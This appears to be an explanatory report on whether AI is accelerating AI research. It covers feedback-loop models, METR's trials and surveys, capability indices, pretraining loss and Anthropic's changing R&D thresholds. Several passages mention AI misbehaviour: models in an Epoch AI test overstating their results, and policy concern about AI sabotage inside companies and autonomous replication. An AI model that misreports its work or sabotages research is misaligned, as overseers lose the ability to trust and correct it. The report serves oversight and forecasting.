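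Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labor and compute were substitutes in their basic model but complements in one that allowed for the growing size of the leading AI systems. The same data support either conclusion, depending on whether useful experiments must be about as large as the best current models. If they must, companies with far more chips than ten years ago still can't run many more of the experiments that matter.

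One reply to the objection is that with better algorithms, experiments need less compute. If training efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This helps less if researchers respond by making every experiment bigger, as they have tended to do. But Forethought's study draws a more hopeful conclusion from this tendency. If the number of experiments at the largest scale hasn't been growing, software has been improving without that growth and may not need it to keep improving.

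Another reply is that computing power for AI research has grown much faster than the number of researchers since the early 2010s. If the two were strong complements, researchers would by now be the scarce input, and adding AI labor would help a great deal. This is a good reason to expect a large speedup at first, but a weaker reason to expect it to continue, because chips would become the scarce input once AI labor was plentiful.

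Training runs are a separate obstacle, since the loop can't run faster than a company can produce new models. If every new model needs three months of training, progress can't double every week. Eth and Davidson replied that more efficient algorithms can also shorten training runs. A company that has made training eight times as efficient could train a model as good as its last one in an eighth of the time. However, any gains it used for speed wouldn't go into making the model better. Some improvements need no new training run at all. Individual techniques applied after training have often improved performance as much as using five times the training compute would, at least in particular domains.

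METR estimated a doubled rate of progress for Anthropic in November 2026. According to Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, progress sped up while training compute grew no faster than before, which is some evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps without extra chips. The estimate doesn't test the more moderate view that chips cap the speedup at several times today's pace, which Davidson found more plausible. It also can't rule out that many new algorithms work only at larger scales, in which case companies would stop finding them if their clusters stopped growing.

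### While people still do some of the research

The formula for doubling times applies to fully automated research. Until then, software that is twice as good doesn't supply twice as much research, because people are still doing part of it. Let *s* be the number of times research effort doubles when software doubles. The time between doublings then changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) / 2^*s*, and progress speeds up by itself only if

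*r* × *s* > 1

Full automation makes *s* equal to 1 and gives the original condition. If each doubling of software raises research effort by only 41%, *s* is one half. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.26 times as long as the one before, and the loop is well below critical. The critical point is at an *s* of 0.83. A company could pass that value without a new model or a change in who runs the research.

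Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close the loop was to this critical point. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many tests of AI models. They calculated that progress accelerates by itself only if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI was helping engineers suggested that each point had added about 9% since coding agents came out. The loop therefore had roughly 60% of the strength it needed, though it was getting stronger. They called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and published it in September, before METR's report. In November, Davidson concluded that the link from capability to research labor was much stronger than he had thought.

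AI doesn't have to automate every last task to pass the critical point. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled a company in which some share of tasks always remains for people but keeps shrinking. Progress accelerates by itself only if two separate returns are both above 1:

- The return on efficiency measures how quickly AI gets cheaper to run on tasks it can already do. If this is all that improves, the company ends up with an enormous amount of AI labor waiting on the tasks that only people can do.
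- The return on capability measures how quickly AI takes over new tasks. If this is all that improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labor over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli used a σ of 0.61 for tasks. At that value, going from 90% to 95% automation raises by nearly sixfold the maximum research that unlimited AI labor could produce, which helps explain his high estimate of the return on capability, 3.45. His estimate of the return on efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle to an explosion. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. The rate was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

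Tadepalli's 49% and the 50% from Davidson and colleagues rest partly on the same few measurements of algorithmic efficiency, so neither independently confirms the other. Tadepalli's model also counts only the chips that run AI researchers. If a shortage of chips for experiments or training would stop an explosion, the true chance is lower.

### Extrapolating from a doubled pace

Cotra inferred from METR's report that Anthropic's researchers were working about ten times as fast. She then considered what would happen if the acceleration compounded. This extrapolation, which she called naive, implies superintelligence within a year.

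How much the pace compounds depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again. The table starts with a company moving at twice its normal pace and measures progress in years of work at the normal pace. The numbers are illustrative and not Cotra's.

| The pace doubles again after each | Progress in the next 12 months | Pace after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 years' worth | 2x |
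| 4 years' worth of progress | 2.5 years' worth | 3.1x |
| 2 years' worth of progress | 3.4 years' worth | 6.5x |
| 1 year's worth of progress | No limit after 8.7 months | No limit |

The two-year row roughly continues the recent trend. Davidson noted that Anthropic's models had improved by about two years' worth while the company's effective labor was growing so quickly. But the actual rate may have been different, and it may not hold. Cotra argues that the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace at 2x. If it grows only fast enough to do that, the company stays in the top row.

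The extrapolation would also fail if the doubling was smaller than it looked or came partly from something other than AI. METR gave a wide range and thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Chips could also become the limit. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Some part of research that AI does badly could hold up the rest. People could also decide to slow down, which Mowshowitz listed first among the ways things might go differently.

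Lifland and colleagues tried several other extrapolations and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff. One of these continued the recent pace with no further acceleration and still gave a date by the end of 2027. The early date therefore doesn't depend on the loop being above the critical point, although what happens afterwards does. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvement is self-sustaining, which is the question at issue.

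At the end of November, people who had seen the same public evidence still disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%.

### Ten times as fast and still below the critical point

A reactor below the critical point can multiply neutrons many times over if a separate source keeps supplying them. When *k* is 0.5, each neutron from the source leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 neutrons in all. When *k* is 0.9, it leads to 10. In general, the total is 1/(1 − *k*). Without the source, the reaction dies away.

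For AI research, hiring and new chips are the source, and *r* × *s* replaces *k*. Suppose hiring and chips double research effort every year and *r* is 1.2, so that software doubles 1.2 times a year without AI's help. If *s* is one half, *r* × *s* is 0.6, and software progress settles at 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times that rate, or three doublings a year. It can stay there while the company keeps hiring and buying chips at the same rate. If *r* × *s* is 0.9, the lasting multiplier is 10. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop was at about 60% of critical strength is compatible with software progress two or three times as fast as it used to be.

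Full automation also brings a large initial speedup (8x in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate), whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is 0.8, progress speeds up by that much and then slows down. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* covers cases like this, in which automation makes AI improve much faster but training and inference compute must keep growing to maintain the pace.

So a multiplier of 2 or 10 does not show whether the critical point has been passed. The multiplier can also be low after that point, because a loop that has only just become self-sustaining may add little to the speed of research, just as a reactor slightly above critical may contain few neutrons at first.

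To settle the question, we would need to see a series of equal software gains, each arriving sooner than the last, at a company whose staff and chips weren't growing. One shorter interval wouldn't be enough, because a new model can give a company a one-time boost. No leading company is likely to stop hiring and buying chips to run the test, so someone would have to estimate how much of the acceleration came from those inputs and subtract it. Cunningham and colleagues asked companies to share the figures needed for this, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Tadepalli calculated that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

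Even with those figures, the signal could be faint. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, the loop starts above the critical point, and each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 30 days, the fifth would take 26 days.

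## Measuring the speedup inside AI companies

A company could measure how much AI speeds up its research by taking AI away from a random half of its researchers for a few months. But the more a company relies on AI, the more this would slow its research, and a company that believed AI had doubled its pace would have little reason to try it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from developers outside the companies, from employees' guesses, and from records that companies keep for other purposes.

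### Trials with and without AI

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and a random draw decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points. The tools they used are now long out of date.

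A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 METR reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, or speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase in time for the first group, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so these figures alone don't rule out that AI had no effect.

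METR didn't trust the results. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

Holding back tasks can hide most of a speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, five of them take nine hours each and the other five take two hours each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, a speedup of 1.8x. But if the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial will measure a speedup of 1.1x. The bias gets worse as AI improves, because there are more tasks that nobody wants to do by hand.

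Agents also made time harder to track, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year before, that its estimates were likely too low, and that the trial was only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

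One alternative is to have each person work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Nobody could then hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people would sign up. Another is to give everyone the same task, as METR later did when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. That removes the choice of tasks that spoiled the second trial, though the result may not apply to work that people choose.

### Asking the people who use it

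Companies can survey their own staff easily and at little cost, but respondents have to compare their last month at work with an imaginary month without AI.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth because of AI). The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can exceed value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but that the project hardly needed.

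Value is closer to researcher uplift, but it is harder to think about. METR asked respondents how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to match it, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would need two months to match one month's work should also say that the fraction is about a half. The answers to the time and fraction questions didn't match well, which suggests that many respondents had no definite number in mind.

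METR looked closely at the seven respondents who gave 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In one other case, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the value had risen less than the quantity. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample probably wasn't typical.

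The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x a year later. The March 2025 estimate is for a time when developers in METR's trial were slower with AI. Those developers were different people from the respondents and did different work, so the two results could both be right, but the difference is a reason to treat the whole series as beliefs about AI's effect rather than measurements of it.

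Anthropic's surveys of its own staff were much smaller. Those for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for its Mythos model was a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service. METR (2026), reviewing the risk report Anthropic published in February, found that the survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey that small, one answer is more than 5% of the total. (METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but because of other evidence.)

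By November 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x, up from 4x in the April survey. Even if both numbers were exaggerated, the threefold rise would be real if staff exaggerated by the same factor each time. That factor may have changed, because the two figures didn't come from the same questionnaire and staff who have heard colleagues talk about a 10x speedup may adjust their own answers.

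METR suggested several ways to make surveys like these more useful. Companies could ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or people who study productivity, who may have a better idea of what the extra work is worth. They could also survey the same people repeatedly to check whether their forecasts match what they later report. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR proposed giving such answers consequences by actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

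### Counting code

Counting code doesn't require anyone to imagine working without AI. Anthropic could get both of its figures, the eightfold rise in merged code and Claude's share of more than 80%, from its own records. Converting these figures into a research speedup requires the assumptions about coding and other work behind Kwa's estimate.

The two counts can be checked against each other. If total code rose eightfold while people kept writing as much by hand as they did before they had AI, Claude's share would be 7/8, or 87.5%. If the share was exactly 80%, people were writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before, which seems unlikely. Probably either the true share was well above 80% or the two counts covered different code.

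Claude's share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If people write half as much code by hand as before and the total is eight times as large, Claude's share is 94%. If the total then doubles while people write the same amount, the share rises only to 97%. The share could also reach 100% with no speedup, if people stopped writing code and waited for Claude to produce the same amount.

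Figures from outside the AI companies may be a poor guide to what happens inside them. In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of the code changes saved to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

### One score from many tests

Instead of measuring the work, one can measure how quickly the models get better. Individual tests are bad for this because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines its tests using item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. In a common version of it, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

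1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right half the time. If its ability rises by 2, it gets 88%, another 2 takes it to 98%, and another 2 to 99.8%. The last two gains in ability are as large as the first but barely affect the score. A few errors in the answer key can hide them, so an index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

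The method doesn't require every model to take every test. If models A and B took one test and B and C took another, B's results put all three on the same scale. Anthropic's own version of the index, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the measure. Few results connect these tests to Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly.

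To look for an acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time and fit one straight line before some date and another after it. If the index rose 15 points a year before the break and 30 afterwards, the rate of progress doubled. Stretching the scale or moving its zero doesn't change this ratio, but it measures the speedup correctly only if ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down.

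A one-time jump can look like a change in slope. If an index steadily rises 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 7 on its release day, the index gains 22 points that year. Progress then looks about 1.5 times as fast, although the pace was the same before and after the jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that goes to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then repeated the test with one more data point. On three of four measures (ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), progress had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.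 The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained their models for that setup. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may have sped up less in other areas. Several other curves fitted the data nearly as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

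### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but, as Lorica points out, didn't have unrestricted access to the models.

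METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval accounts for the scatter of the scores around the fitted lines, but not for the choice of which models to include or how to fit the lines. Those choices matter at least as much as the scatter, since METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 when it varied them.

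METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case the 1.4 is the misleading figure.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though some researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

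Outsiders can examine the 1.9x, but they mostly have to trust METR on the 80%, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

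METR's estimate is more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Neither had Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had predicted a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. But METR also had reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from the company (a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work), and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing the redactions. It isn't obvious whether such pressures would raise or lower the estimate, since a high number alarms regulators but also attracts investors. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

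METR listed ways its estimate could be wrong. The true acceleration could be higher if automation was closer than it appeared. It could be lower if factors other than AI had contributed more to progress, or if progress had been unusually slow during METR's baseline period. If AECI rose 15 points a year in that period but 20 was normal, the recent pace of 29 would be a 1.45x acceleration, not 1.9x. Scores on many of Anthropic's tests were also close to the maximum.

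News reports left out some of these conditions. Scripps News wrote in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for tasks with clear instructions and answers, and METR considered the link to other kinds of work uncertain.

### A jump, a late start or a real speedup

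Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's unreleased models ruled out the possibility that progress had jumped once, when Mythos came out, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x, because they continued the steep part of the curve. The data from released models alone could still be explained by a single jump.

There could still have been a jump as well as an acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. The chart has few models, and dprkay took two of the unreleased ones to be versions of public models because they shared dates with them and scored within 1.7 points of them, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. With so few independent points, the data probably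 can't distinguish 1.6x from 1.9x.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of comments by a pseudonymous writer, raised a different objection in response to METR's report. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic was just getting the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

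This would also help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4x when METR includes other developers, since the baseline would already include OpenAI's faster pace. It is partly compatible with METR's view that other factors contributed at first. But METR thought AI was mainly responsible for the pace in late 2026, which is a separate question from what started the acceleration.

More AECI scores may not show whether reasoning training or AI's help with research caused the acceleration. If reasoning training did, Anthropic's line should stay at its new slope. If AI did, the line could get steeper, but its slope could also stay the same, because AI's help has to keep growing just to offset ideas getting harder to find. Only a further acceleration would clearly favor the AI explanation. Data on how Anthropic found its recent improvements would be more useful, but the company redacted much of it.

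Combined revenue can mislead in a similar way, because its growth rate can rise even when no individual company is growing faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company's revenue starts at 10 and triples every year, while another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third.

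### Pretraining loss falling seven times as fast

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It measured the perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own systems that it had kept out of their training data. A model with a perplexity of 4 does about as well as someone choosing among four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

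*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, these rates correspond to perplexity falling about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

A fall in loss doesn't convert into research speed at any fixed rate, because the same fall can be easy to achieve at one stage and very hard at another. Such a result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's research was going seven times as fast, though it could easily be reported that way. The ratio is also large partly because the earlier slope was so shallow.

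gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed a reason for that. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. If so, the slow years were too slow and the fast months too fast. Imagine that steady work would have lowered loss by 0.05 a year for three years. If problems with training held back most of the gains, loss might instead fall by 0.02, 0.02 and 0.11. The last year looks 5.5 times as fast as the ones before, but the total is still 0.15.

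That explanation fits the timing well, and gw thought it should be the default until someone found a better one, without claiming it was definitely right. If it is right, the steep fall in loss should end once OpenAI has used up its delayed ideas and spare computing power. If loss keeps falling as quickly through 2027, the backlog will be a much weaker explanation.

Pretraining loss also leaves out what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning, when it is trained to solve science problems and write code as an assistant. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan also wrote that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development, and that a complete system of limits would have to make up for them.

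The difference between the two stages may explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while two capability indices, ECI and METR's MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output while they work on a problem. A model could become much better at predicting text but gain less from this extra output, so its test scores would improve less than expected from its loss. METR published the hypothesis as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

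### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | Figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 1.2x | Similar tasks without AI |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4x to 2x | Respondents' guesses about working without AI |
| METR's survey, speed | 3x | The same |
| Anthropic's code per contributor | 8x | 2021–2024 |
| Anthropic's AECI scores | 1.9x | March 2024 to October 2025 |
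| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1x | 2022 to early 2026 |

Several of these findings could be true at once. A company could produce eight times as much code and still progress less than twice as fast, because coding is only part of research and research is only part of what drives progress. The trial used tools from 2025, while the AECI figure includes unreleased models from the second half of 2026. The loss figure is from OpenAI and the code figure is from Anthropic, and the two companies may have sped up by different amounts.

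The harder disagreement is about which kinds of work AI has improved at. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizons with much longer tasks and some that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and computers can't easily check whether a research direction was a good choice.

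In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a test closer to actual research, asking models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

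These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because Epoch AI tested what models could invent on their own. A researcher who supplies the idea can still use AI to write the code, run twenty variations and find the bugs, and so test far more ideas in a year. But the results matter for how long the acceleration can last, because if people have to keep choosing the directions, their judgment will increasingly limit the pace as everything else gets faster.

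It would be easier to tell how far the speedup has gone if companies reported the same things in the same way. METR would like several AI companies to use its survey questions, so that a 4x at one meant the same as a 4x at another. Loss could also be a shared measure, and Kaplan offered to work with other companies on one. But OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code. For a comparison, the companies would all need to use the same text and make sure that none of their models had trained on it.

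## Speedup thresholds in company safety policies

A company that can't measure its speedup precisely can still commit to an alarm point, a value stated in advance at which a named party must take a named action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for self-improving AI in their safety policies, but the thresholds are based on different quantities. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold four times since introducing it in 2024.

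### Anthropic's thresholds before 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which is roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model with this ability would automatically have needed stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. It also added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, because such AI might improve faster than the company could evaluate it.

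Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on March 31, 2025, split the new threshold in two:

- AI R&D-4 was the ability to do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely.
- AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

Anthropic set a numerical threshold for AI R&D-5, which would be met if Anthropic observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that in that period training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year, or about 1,200-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

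The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring the total magnifies any error in the factor. If the true factor was 2, the trigger should have been about 550-fold, and if it was 5, about 3,500-fold. The numerical test also didn't depend on what had caused the growth. A company that used about 120 times as much training compute as the year before, with algorithms improving at their usual rate, would have met it without any help from AI. And because the test was based on the world's most capable model, a competitor's progress could have met Anthropic's threshold.

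Both thresholds required safeguards. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic needed security that could stop non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also had to write an "affirmative case" explaining what harm a model with the wrong goals could do and how the company had prevented it. AI R&D-5 required at least enough security to stop states. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote allowed the company to lower the requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

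Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) kept both thresholds but narrowed the security standard. Anthropic explained that the danger at AI R&D-4 was mostly sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights. The affirmative case was therefore the more important of the two safeguards at that level.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in a public log of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. But it added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the threshold for entry-level research.

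### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026. It has one threshold for automated research, covering AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, and its working test is whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A separate new threshold covers AI systems with the access and ability to commit serious sabotage, which was the main concern behind AI R&D-4.

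Readers pointed out that the working test was ambiguous. It could have meant that AI doubled the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or that it doubled the productivity of researchers. Doubling the rate of progress could require making researchers nine times as productive.

In version 3.1, effective April 2, Anthropic made clear that it meant the rate of progress. It described the revision as mostly clarification, but it also changed the baseline. Version 3.0 compared progress with 2018–2024, while version 3.1 compared it with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", a hypothetical rate that, unlike past progress, nobody can observe.

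The new baseline created a problem if progress without AI was slowing down. Suppose ideas had become so hard to find that people alone would advance at 60% of the old pace, and AI raised this to 120%. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the company would be moving only 20% faster than before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, added a second comparison to exclude such cases. The rate of progress now also has to be double the fastest rate of extended progress Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI.

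The table applies the three versions to an imaginary index of AI capability. The index rose by an average of 10 points a year in 2018–2024 and by 15 a year in its fastest extended period without much help from AI. In this example, AI accounts for any difference between the first two columns.

| Points a year expected without AI | Points a year with AI | Version 3.0: at least 20 | Version 3.1: at least double the first column | Version 3.4: the same, and at least 30 |
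|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | No | Yes | No |
| 10 | 22 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic explained the July change by saying that if AI is only making up for a slowdown, progress may stay at the same pace instead of accelerating. The company wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The doubling therefore stands in for something like the older idea of a single self-improvement threshold.

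The explanation makes sense, but the change could only make the threshold harder to meet, and it came when Anthropic may have been close to meeting it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed even the stricter version by July 15, a week after it took effect.

### What the July 2026 test requires

Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, an AI system that does the same work for $4 million would count. This part of the test needs no baseline and could be met even if progress wasn't speeding up.

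The other way is through "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" aggregate AI capabilities to progress at twice both comparison rates. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

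The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the doubling appears in its data. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind the tested models has already happened, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out. But Anthropic set no limit on how far ahead it may look and no minimum confidence for the forecast. A 60% chance of doubling within three months and a 90% chance within three years would both count as expecting it, though they call for different levels of urgency. Anthropic relied on the word "expect" in November 2026, when it announced that it had met the threshold.

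The policy's requirement of three generations of models applies to the baseline, not the doubled rate. It defines "extended progress", so that one unusually good release can't set the rate that later progress has to beat. If a company releases a new generation every six months, the baseline must cover at least 18 months. Anthropic doesn't say how long the doubled rate has to last, so a short burst could count, provided it seemed likely to lead to more acceleration.

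Anthropic also doesn't say when AI's contributions to its research became "significant". If its fastest stretch was in 2025, when Claude was already writing a lot of its code, that stretch belongs in the baseline only if Claude's help was still minor. If progress in that stretch was 20 points a year and the fastest earlier rate was 14, the required rate is 40 with the 2025 stretch included and 28 without it. Anthropic also has to choose how to measure aggregate capabilities, because the threshold doesn't specify an index.

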